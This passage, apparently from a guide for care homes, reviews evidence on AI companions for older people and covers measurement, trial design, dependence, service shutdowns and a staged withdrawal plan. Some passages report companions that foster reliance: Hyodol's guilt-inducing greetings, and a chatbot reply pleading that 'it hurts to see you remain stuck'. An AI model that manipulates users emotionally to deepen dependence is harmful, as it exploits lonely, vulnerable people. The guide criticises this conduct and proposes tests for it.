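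ElliQ also asked the survey questions itself, which may have led users to give more favorable answers. Broadbent and colleagues give the wording of the loneliness result in their wider survey of 173 users, some of whom were also in the New York sample. In that survey, 80% agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. The statement covers only time spent with the robot, so a user could agree with it and still be as lonely as before at other times.

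Suppose that 100 people receive a companion, 60 answer a survey, and 57 of those 60 say they feel less lonely. The survey result would be 95%, which leaves out the 40 people who didn't answer.

- Among the people who replied, 95% feel less lonely.
- Among everyone who received the device, 57% are known to feel less lonely. The true share could be anywhere from 57% to 97%, depending on the 40 who did not reply.
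- The survey does not show how far loneliness fell. If each of the 57 improved by two points on the 20-to-80 scale and nobody else changed, the average for all 100 would fall by 1.1 points.

The same correction applies to the wider survey. The 80% of respondents who felt less lonely were about half of the 278 people the researchers approached. That is still respectable, but without a control group the survey can't show whether ElliQ caused the improvement.

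Intuition Robotics does not clarify the 95% figure in *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program On Older New Yorkers' Quality* (2024). The company asks what the figure means "exactly" and answers with usage figures, including more than 30 interactions a day, but gives no loneliness scores from before or after.

Broadbent told Demaitre that the company had primarily run the wider study and that a randomised trial was the next step. Demaitre's article mentions "randomized controls", but the paper describes none and calls for randomised trials. The Star reported that by July 2024 New York had handed out some 900 devices and made the programme a recurring budget item at about US$700,000 a year. Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026) still repeated the 95% figure in March 2026.

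New York could have tested ElliQ quite cheaply. It was handing out the robots over many months, and Hoodline mentions a waiting list. The state could have chosen at random who got one first, then compared the loneliness scores of people who had a robot with those of people still waiting. Any programme with more applicants than devices can do the same.

### Companions built on language models

There is even less evidence about language-model companions, and older results don't apply well to them. Intuition Robotics said in January 2024 that it had built generative AI into ElliQ, so the 95% figure is for an earlier version.

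The most relevant controlled study in the scoping review of generative AI lasted two months and included 60 older people living alone. Social isolation, loneliness and depression improved significantly more in the half who received an "AI care robot" than in the control group. The review gives no effect sizes and does not specify whether the robot used a language model.

Another review, *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, includes only one AI study, in which people aged 75 and over reported less loneliness after using an Amazon Alexa speaker. In one of the few robot studies it covers, loneliness differed significantly between people who had a parrot-shaped robot and a control group. Care homes can't use any of these results to estimate the effect of a language-model companion, so a home that buys one now should measure the effect itself.

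### How to measure wellbeing without a questionnaire

Many residents with dementia can still answer a short question about how they feel now, so staff should ask before relying on observation. "Are you enjoying this?" is easier to answer than a question about the past two weeks. There are several alternatives in the trials for residents who cannot answer reliably.

| What to measure | How to measure it | What can mislead |
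|---|---|---|
| Mood | An observer records visible pleasure, anger, fear, sadness or a neutral expression | Illness can make a contented person's face look blank |
| Engagement | The observer records looking, talking, touching and joining in with others | A resident may stare at something that worries her |
| Agitation | Staff rate how often 14 behaviours occurred in the past two weeks | Staff forget forms, and know who has the device |
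| Sleep and activity | A bed sensor or armband records rest and movement | Fewer steps can mean calm or inactivity |

Lu and colleagues list an analysis in which step counts from armbands dropped more, by day and by night, among residents with PARO, the robotic seal. Walking less is good for a resident who paces in distress at night but bad for one who used to walk to lunch. Somebody who knows the resident therefore has to decide in advance which changes would be improvements for her.

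A care home can measure residents' mood without video. An observer can sit nearby and tick one emotion each minute for 15 minutes before a session, 15 minutes during it, and another 15 minutes an hour later. The last period matters because a companion that cheers a resident up only while it is talking may do little for the rest of their day.

Two observers should first watch the same residents to check whether they agree. Percentage agreement can be misleading when an emotion is rare, because the observers will often agree by chance that it is absent. For example, if each observer recorded pleasure in a random 10% of minutes, they would still agree on about 82% of minutes. If they actually agree on 90%, they have achieved only 8 of the 18 percentage points available above chance. This ratio, called **kappa**, is 0.44 here and was 0.95 in Moyle and colleagues' trial. If kappa is low, the home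 should agree on clearer examples of each emotion before it starts measuring.

### Minutes of use and time with people

Minutes of use are easy to count, which is probably why suppliers report them so often. Hoodline reports about 37 interactions and 23 minutes of use a day for active ElliQ users, or roughly 37 seconds per interaction. The same figures could come from someone who welcomed every exchange or from a confused man who asked one question 20 times because he didn't remember the answer.

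Heavy use may mean that a resident likes the companion, that nobody else is available, or that she can't work out how to end the conversation. Usage data are still worth keeping because they help explain a disappointing result. A better introduction might help if residents hardly touched the device, but more use probably won't help those who used it daily and felt no better.

Device logs also can't show how residents' contact with other people changed. Thalia Porteny, an ethicist at Columbia University, told The Star that in the worst case a companion robot could make people not want to interact with friends. In Broadbent and colleagues' survey, 56% of users said ElliQ helped them connect with others. The effect could differ from person to person, so a home should record each resident's contact with others directly.

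An observer can time each resident's conversations with staff, relatives and other residents for two days before the companion arrives and two days in each later month. The observer should record talk during washing or dressing separately, because that care continues with or without the companion and would hide a drop in other conversation. The visitors' book and a short note from relatives can be used to track visits and calls.

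Suppose that human conversation outside care tasks falls from 40 to 28 minutes a day among residents with a companion, and from 40 to 37 among similar residents without one. The companion is then associated with a loss of about nine minutes of human conversation a day. If the residents with a companion also talk to it for 23 minutes a day, their total conversation rises from 40 to 51 minutes, which would look like a success in a usage report. The manager should decide beforehand how large a fall in human contact would be unacceptable, and tell staff that residents with a companion still get their usual visits.

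### A minimal evaluation of an AI companion

One care home is usually too small to measure an average benefit. By a common rule of thumb, the number of people a trial needs in each group is about 16 divided by the square of the effect size, which gives it an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Lu and colleagues found an effect size of 0.37 for agitation, which would require 117 people per group. A 60-resident home, with 30 people in each group, could reliably detect only effects of about 0.73 or more, which would be surprisingly large for a companion.

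A trial needs more people if it assigns whole homes to each group, because residents of the same home tend to have similar scores. In the Australian trial, differences between homes accounted for 6.8% of the variation in staff-rated agitation. With 15 residents in each home, this nearly doubles the number required, to about 228 per group. Differences between homes were much smaller on the video measures, perhaps because staff in different homes use the rating form differently.

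An AI companion usually stays in one person's room, so homes can assign individual residents and avoid most of this penalty. About eight homes with 60 residents each could run the trial together if half of their residents took part. A minimal design would be:

1. **Compare the companion with something simpler.** A radio or music player is a fair substitute if a care worker spends the same time setting it up. If the home's real alternative is a volunteer, the control group should get a volunteer.

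2. **Let someone outside the homes assign residents at random.** Both groups should start in the same week, so that summer, a flu outbreak or a new manager affects them equally.

3. **Choose one main outcome in advance.** The share of observed minutes with visible pleasure would be reasonable. Observers should record it at a time when both devices are out of sight, so that they don't know who has which.

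4. **Measure before the start and after two, 12 and 26 weeks.** The early measurement captures novelty, and the later ones show whether anything remains.

5. **Include everyone in the results.** Residents who refuse, stop or lose interest stay in the group to which they were assigned. The report should also say how many of them there were.

6. **Record harms and changes.** The log should cover distress, bad advice, human contact and every change of model. The supplier should keep the same version throughout if it can, because a major update in week six would make the result an average of two products.

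7. **Give the data to an independent analyst.** The homes should agree to publish the result before anyone knows what it is.

A home that can't join such a trial can still test whether a companion suits one resident. Suppose staff divide ten weeks into five pairs and toss a coin to decide which week of each pair includes the companion. Each evening, after staff have put the device away, someone who doesn't know the schedule rates the resident's mood. If the companion made no difference, her mood would be better in the companion week of all five pairs only about 3% of the time. A better mood in four of the five would be much weaker evidence, since chance alone would produce at least that many about 19% of the time. This test suits only a resident who doesn't mind the companion coming and going, and staff should stop the test if she becomes upset when they take the companion away.

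## Preventing harmful dependence and planning withdrawal

A resident who gets upset when staff take away her companion robot may be dependent on it, or may simply have enjoyed it. Dependence means relying on a system so much that losing it, or continuing to use it, harms the person's functioning, relationships or mood. Reliance is harmful when losing the system leaves someone worse off than if she had never had it, or when using it displaces something she needs. By this standard, relying on a hearing aid isn't usually harmful. Someone who loses one struggles to follow conversations, but no more than if she had never owned it, and she probably talked to people more while she had it.

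### Lost skills, distress and missing staff

Dependence on care technology can take three forms:

- **Practical dependence** is the loss of a skill or routine. A resident stops checking the calendar by her door because a voice tells her the day, and then can't work it out when the device is off.
- **Emotional dependence** is distress when the system is absent, or withdrawal from other people while it is there.
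- **Organisational dependence** arises when a home or public service cuts staff, visits or night rounds because the system exists.

Dementia makes practical dependence hard to recognise, because residents lose skills anyway. Staff can compare tasks that the assistant prompts with similar tasks that it doesn't. If a resident can no longer get dressed without a prompt but still lays the table by herself, the prompts may be part of the cause. If both skills decline together, dementia is the more likely explanation, and the prompts may be helping her do things she could no longer do alone.

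An organisation's dependence on a system can harm residents who have never used it. Suppose a 60-resident home replaces its night rounds, done every two hours, with sensors and cuts one night worker. If the sensors fail, staff have to check the rooms in person again. At two minutes per room, each round takes two hours, so the rounds would need one worker for the whole ten-hour shift, which is the position the home cut.

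### Treating a doll as family

In *Dual impacts of anthropomorphic relationships with companion robots at home*, Yoon, Lee and Sohn (2026) studied older South Koreans living alone with Hyodol, the talking doll shaped like a grandchild. They used grounded theory, a qualitative method in which researchers build categories from people's accounts instead of testing an existing hypothesis.

Users treated the doll as human by feeling warmth towards it, talking to it as though it understood them, regarding it as competent, and looking after it in return. They gained emotional support, social engagement, mental stimulation and more autonomy. But Yoon and colleagues also found excessive dependence, frustration, and anxiety about the care that user and doll gave each other. Because the study was qualitative, it can't show how common these harms are.

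The anxiety may come partly from the design. The head of the company that makes Hyodol told AFP that she made the character dependent on its user because many older Koreans feel empty when nobody needs them (*In aging South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly*, Arab News, 2026). The doll asks users to pat its head or share their snacks. When they come home, it says, "I waited for you all day", and asks to come along next time. Being needed can help a lonely person, but a user who takes the greeting literally may feel guilty about going out.

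*Can AI robots replace family?* (Inquirer, 2026) reports Korea Herald interviews with four users of companion robots from local welfare programmes. One man said reminders from his Hyodol doll had got him out of bed earlier and walking again. When it broke down and the repair took a month, he "felt so empty". A woman who received a Hyodol for a three-month trial could not bear to give it back. Another man said his conversations at senior centres rarely last long, so he wants to get home quickly to talk to his robot, Dasom. He also said he now needs much less psychiatric medication. If a doctor has reduced someone's medication while they had a companion, the doctor should know before anyone takes the companion away.

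Care workers do some of the dolls' upkeep. Slap My Bot's *Bury me with my Hyodol* quotes a Rest of World report in which half a dozen care workers in the Guro district said that maintaining the dolls had added to their workload but was worth it.

A programme can shorten the gaps during repairs by keeping spare dolls. If 100 dolls each broke once every two years and repairs took a month, about four would be away for repair at any time, and six spares would be enough about 87% of the time. Staff should copy the user's name, reminders and settings to the spare, and tell the user that it is a different doll.

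### Heavy chatbot use, loneliness and dependence

Researchers have measured dependence more systematically with chatbots, though mostly in younger people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

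People who spent more time with ChatGPT finished the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so the study can't show that heavy use caused these outcomes. For example, someone whose best friend moved away in the second week might have felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of the move. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

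The results are also weak evidence about care homes. The participants' average age was 40, with a standard deviation of 11.6 years, so if their ages were normally distributed, only about one of the 981 was over 75. Older participants were more likely to be dependent at the end of the study, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, not much more than the 23 minutes reported for active users of ElliQ, the tabletop companion.

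Two of the findings may still help staff recognize dependence. Among heavier users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence than open-ended ones, so a resident who asks an assistant all day what to do next could be growing dependent even if she never mentions her feelings. At average levels of use, people with the expressive voice were less dependent than people who typed, so a warm voice is not necessarily the problem.

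A smaller trial did include a group without a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Companions are therefore not inherently addictive, though three weeks of assigned chats may be too short for a strong attachment to form.

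The most relevant evidence on older people is a survey of 427 residents of Guangzhou, China, aged 60 or over, 168 of whom used AI for companionship. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) compared users and non-users on a three-question loneliness scale, which usually runs from 3 to 9. After adjustment for health, household and other circumstances, users scored lower than non-users, by 1.6 points among people with relatively weak ties to family and friends and by 0.7 points among those with relatively strong ties.

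Among the users, however, those who scored one point higher on a scale of emotional dependence scored an average of 0.75 points higher on loneliness, even at the same frequency of use. A single survey of volunteers can't show whether dependence makes people lonelier or lonelier people become more dependent. Either way, tracking only minutes of use would miss this kind of dependence.

Studies of people with dementia are much smaller. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* describes eight people with early-stage dementia who tried a companion based on GPT-4 for about a month. They liked the novelty but wanted more consistent and meaningful conversation, and they stressed that the companion could not replace people. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, a systematic review, lists over-reliance and attachment among the risks.

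### When the alternative is no company

Some people would have nobody without an artificial companion, though critics usually compare it with a human visitor. Discussing ElliQ, New York's head of services for older people told Fry (2023), in *She was overwhelmed with loneliness after losing her husband of 65 years*: "I can't snap my fingers and make somebody show up at Mrs. Jones' house."

The costs support his argument. ElliQ's subscription cost $30 a month, after an initial $250. At the median American care worker's wage of $15.43 an hour, $30 would pay for less than two hours of company a month, before travel. One 84-year-old widow in Fry's article had ElliQ to talk to every day, and when she fell, it heard her call and rang her neighbour. The Guangzhou survey also fits the argument, since the difference in loneliness between users and non-users was largest among people with the fewest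 human ties.

I find this convincing for someone who lives alone and rarely has visitors, even if she becomes quite attached. It is weaker in a care home, where managers partly decide how much company residents get. A home that cuts a resident's visits can't defend the companion by saying she has nobody else. Families may also reduce visits without meaning to. The nurse who recommended Hyodol to the woman in the AFP report worried that relatives would visit less if they thought a device was looking after their parents. A fair assessment therefore compares the device with the company a person would have had without it.

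### What happened when researchers took the robots back

Few researchers have followed older people after taking away a companion robot. *Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults* (2023) describes 13 people in the suburbs of Osaka who had a small talking humanoid called RoBoHoN for one to four months. Their average age was 83, and most had mild cognitive decline or none. Twelve lived in their own homes and one in a private room in a nursing home. Two months after taking the robot away, researchers interviewed them and relatives or staff who knew them.

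Nine people said they had felt lonely for between a day and a week after the robot was gone. One said she had not felt lonely at all, but her daughter suspected she had forgotten the robot. Three took much longer to get over it. One woman still thought about the robot around seven times a day after two months, although day care and a talking thermometer lent by a neighbour had helped.

The nursing-home resident did worst. She had screamed and yelled every day before the robot arrived, and staff said she did so more often after it was removed, especially at night. They realised only then how much it had calmed her. She scored 27 out of 30 on a standard cognitive test, among the highest in the group, so a home can't assume that only residents with severe dementia will struggle when a robot is withdrawn.

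Some of the robot's good effects lasted after it was gone. The same resident kept opening her curtains and getting up on time, habits she had learned from RoBoHoN. Another woman said she had become more open with people. None of the 13 regretted having had the robot.

The average loneliness rating rose from 1.8 out of 5 when the robot left to 2.8 two months later. But nobody measured loneliness before the robot arrived, so people may have been returning to their usual level. The study may also understate attachment, because three of the 18 original participants bought their own robot when the trial ended and the researchers excluded them. The researchers also excluded two people who withdrew.

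### When the supplier ends the service

A supplier's closure can end a service for every user at once, without letting a care home choose when to end its own pilot. Embodied, the maker of Moxie, a $799 robot that talked and played games with children, closed after an investor pulled out. According to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024), the company offered no refunds and told owners that the robots would probably stop working within days because they depended on a cloud service.

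Embodied kept the service going a little longer and released software that let owners run Moxie at home. Its *OpenMoxie Release* told them to install an update before the servers closed at the end of January, and to ask for help on Reddit because there was no customer support. Many parents could manage that, but an 85-year-old living alone probably couldn't.

Gizmodo's *Failed Robot Toy Jibo Tells Users Goodbye* describes how Jibo, an earlier household robot, announced its own shutdown by telling owners that it had enjoyed their time together and that its functions would soon be limited. One owner told WHYY for *Be wary of robot emotions; 'simulated love is never love'* that her heart broke, even though she had been thinking of moving Jibo to a spare room. A resident with dementia who heard such an announcement might think that someone was dying.

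A service can also continue while the model behind it changes. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then restored GPT-4o within days after users protested. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using the protest's hashtag, so they can't show how common either was among ChatGPT users. Lai found that people objected to losing the choice of model as well as to losing GPT-4o itself.

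OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Low use may be a good reason to retire a model, but it doesn't help a resident who still uses that model every day.

| Change | Notice | What users lost | What kept running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jibo's servers close | A farewell message from the robot | Probably its online functions, such as answering questions | Limited functions |
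| Moxie's maker closes | Days at first, then until the end of January | Conversation and games | A home version for owners who could install it |
| GPT-4o's first removal | None beyond the launch of GPT-5 | The model and its conversational style | GPT-5, and GPT-4o again within days for paying users |
| GPT-4o's retirement | 15 days | The model in ordinary ChatGPT use | Old conversations, continued by newer models |

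OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says business customers could keep using GPT-4o in customised chatbots slightly longer, until 3 April. Developers could still use a version of it through OpenAI's programming interface. However, Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that on 17 February OpenAI withdrew the version that tracked ChatGPT, and that the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024. A companion built on that interface could therefore change character even though OpenAI still offered a model called "GPT-4o".

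### Safeguards during use

**Prompts to spend time with other people** should be specific. In the MIT and OpenAI study, about 23% of ChatGPT's text messages reminded users of the value of human connection, yet people who typed were more dependent than people who talked by voice for the same amount of time. General reminders may therefore do little. A prompt such as "Tea is at three in the lounge. Shall I ask Maria to walk down with you?" gives a resident something to do, provided that Maria is on duty and the assistant can ask her.

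**A companion should never plead with a resident to stay.** *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a chatbot telling a user that "it hurts to see you remain stuck", in a reply the researchers thought might deepen the user's reliance. When a resident says goodbye, a companion should say something like "Enjoy your lunch" and stop. A tester can say "I have to go, my daughter is here" in 20 separate conversations and reject the companion if it complains, asks another question or mentions waiting in any of them.

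A supplier's general safety claims can't replace this test. *GrandGuard* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten language models 500 prompts that could be risky for older people, including some about unhealthy reliance on AI. The share of safe replies ranged from 23% to 90%. When asked directly, most models recognised at least 60% of the prompts as unsafe, but they often still answered them badly. Adding a separate program that checked for these risks before the model replied raised one model's share of safe replies from 40% to 92%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

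**Planned days without the system** can reveal dependence before an unplanned failure does. Staff could start with an afternoon in the second week and work up to one day a week. They should choose ordinary days, because a visit from a grandchild would hide distress, and should give any reminders the system usually gives. A client living alone needs a phone call or visit on those days. If a break causes serious distress, staff should give the system back and try a shorter break later.

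The home also needs to test whether the staff on the normal rota can cope without the system. It could switch off an assistant for one shift every three months, with extra staff on call. It should not switch off emergency sensors unless it has enough people to replace them.

The thresholds below are judgement calls, because no trial has established when reliance becomes harmful.

| Warning sign | Threshold | First response |
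|---|---|---|
| Refuses meals, visits or activities to stay with the companion | Twice in a week | Offer to bring it along, switched off, and review its use |
| Talks less with people | A quarter below her earlier level for two weeks | Restore or add visits before restricting the companion |
| Is distressed when it is off | More than an hour, on two planned breaks | Shorten the breaks and rule out sudden removal |
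| Can't do something she used to do unaided | Three of five attempts without a prompt | Practise it with a care worker, and check for illness |
| Goes without food or sleep to look after it | Once | Tell a nurse the same day and change the script |
| Gets fewer staff visits than her care plan requires | Any week | The manager restores them |

A fallback sheet in the resident's room should list what she uses the system for, the songs and topics she likes, and who does each job if the system fails. If it normally reminds her to drink, a named care worker does so that day, and if it normally calms her in the evening, somebody sits with her instead.

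**The contract**, which should already require notice of model updates for retesting, should also cover the end of the service:

- The supplier gives at least ten weeks' notice before it closes the service, retires a model or changes the companion's personality.
- The old version stays available during that time, except where keeping it would be unsafe.
- The home can export reminders, settings and, where the resident has agreed, her conversations, in a form that staff can read without the product.
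- A replacement arrives within two working days if a device fails.
- The supplier deletes the resident's data when she stops, and confirms this in writing.

Ten weeks is much longer than the 15 days GPT-4o's users had. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a "limited transition period" during which institutions can switch on some older models, so longer access is possible, but a home should get the length of that period in writing. A bankrupt supplier may not be able to keep its promises, so the home should pay monthly instead of years in advance and ask for an offline mode that it can test before signing.

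### An eight-week withdrawal plan

Suppose a 12-week pilot of an AI companion is ending for Mrs Hall, who has moderate dementia. She talks to it for about 20 minutes after lunch and another 20 at seven in the evening, when she is often restless.

The home should first ask whether the resident needs to give up the device. In the Osaka study, three of the 18 participants bought their own robot and one got noticeably worse without it. At that rate, one or two residents in a six-person pilot would have good reason to keep the device. The home should set aside money for this before the pilot begins, because it may not be able to afford it afterwards.

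If Mrs Hall's companion does have to go, staff can replace it one session at a time.

| Week | Companion | Company from people | What staff check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both sessions | As usual | What she uses it for, and how many days she is distressed |
| 2 | Both sessions | A care worker or volunteer joins in | Which songs and topics she enjoys with a person |
| 3 | Evenings only | The same person visits after lunch | Whether she asks for it, eats and rests |
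| 4 | Evenings only | The same | Whether she is settled enough to continue |
| 5 | Four evenings | Someone sits with her on the other three | Distress at seven o'clock, and sleep |
| 6 | Two evenings | Someone sits with her on the other five | The same |
| 7 | Off and out of sight, but still in the building | Both sessions, every day | Distress each day, with a review after seven days |
| 8 | Off | The same | Whether to return it, find a substitute or let it go |
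| 15 | Gone | Whatever now suits her | Mood, sleep and contact, about two months after her last session |

If she is distressed on at least three more days in a week than in week 1, staff should go back to the previous week's schedule. If a second attempt also fails, the home should keep the companion or find a similar one. The review in week 7 comes after seven days because most people in the Osaka results adjusted within a week. The check in week 15 is for people like the nursing-home resident, who was still struggling after two months.

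The Osaka researchers suggested returning the robot to people who still want it after a week. One nursing-home resident's caregiver disagreed, fearing that the resident would have to go through the loss again. Nobody has tested whether returning it is better, or whether a gradual withdrawal is kinder than a quick one. Someone with severe memory loss may experience each evening without the companion as a new loss. But if Mrs Hall never asks for it on those evenings, staff can skip ahead to week 7.

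When she does ask, the care worker can say, "The talking machine has gone back. Shall we put your songs on?" Staff should not say that it has died or that it misses her. They should also switch off any farewell message beforehand. If she wants to talk about the machine, they should let her.

By week 7, the plan takes two 20-minute sessions of staff time a day, or four hours and 40 minutes a week. The manager should put these sessions on the rota before withdrawing the companion. Volunteers and relatives can cover some of them. If nobody can cover them, the home has become dependent on the companion too, and withdrawing it would leave Mrs Hall with less company than she has now.

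If the supplier gives only a few days' notice, staff should start both daily sessions immediately, using the fallback sheet, and spend the remaining days joining in her conversations with the companion. Before the servers close, they should also export her settings and any conversations she has agreed to keep. Care workers can use these records, and a new companion may be able to as well.
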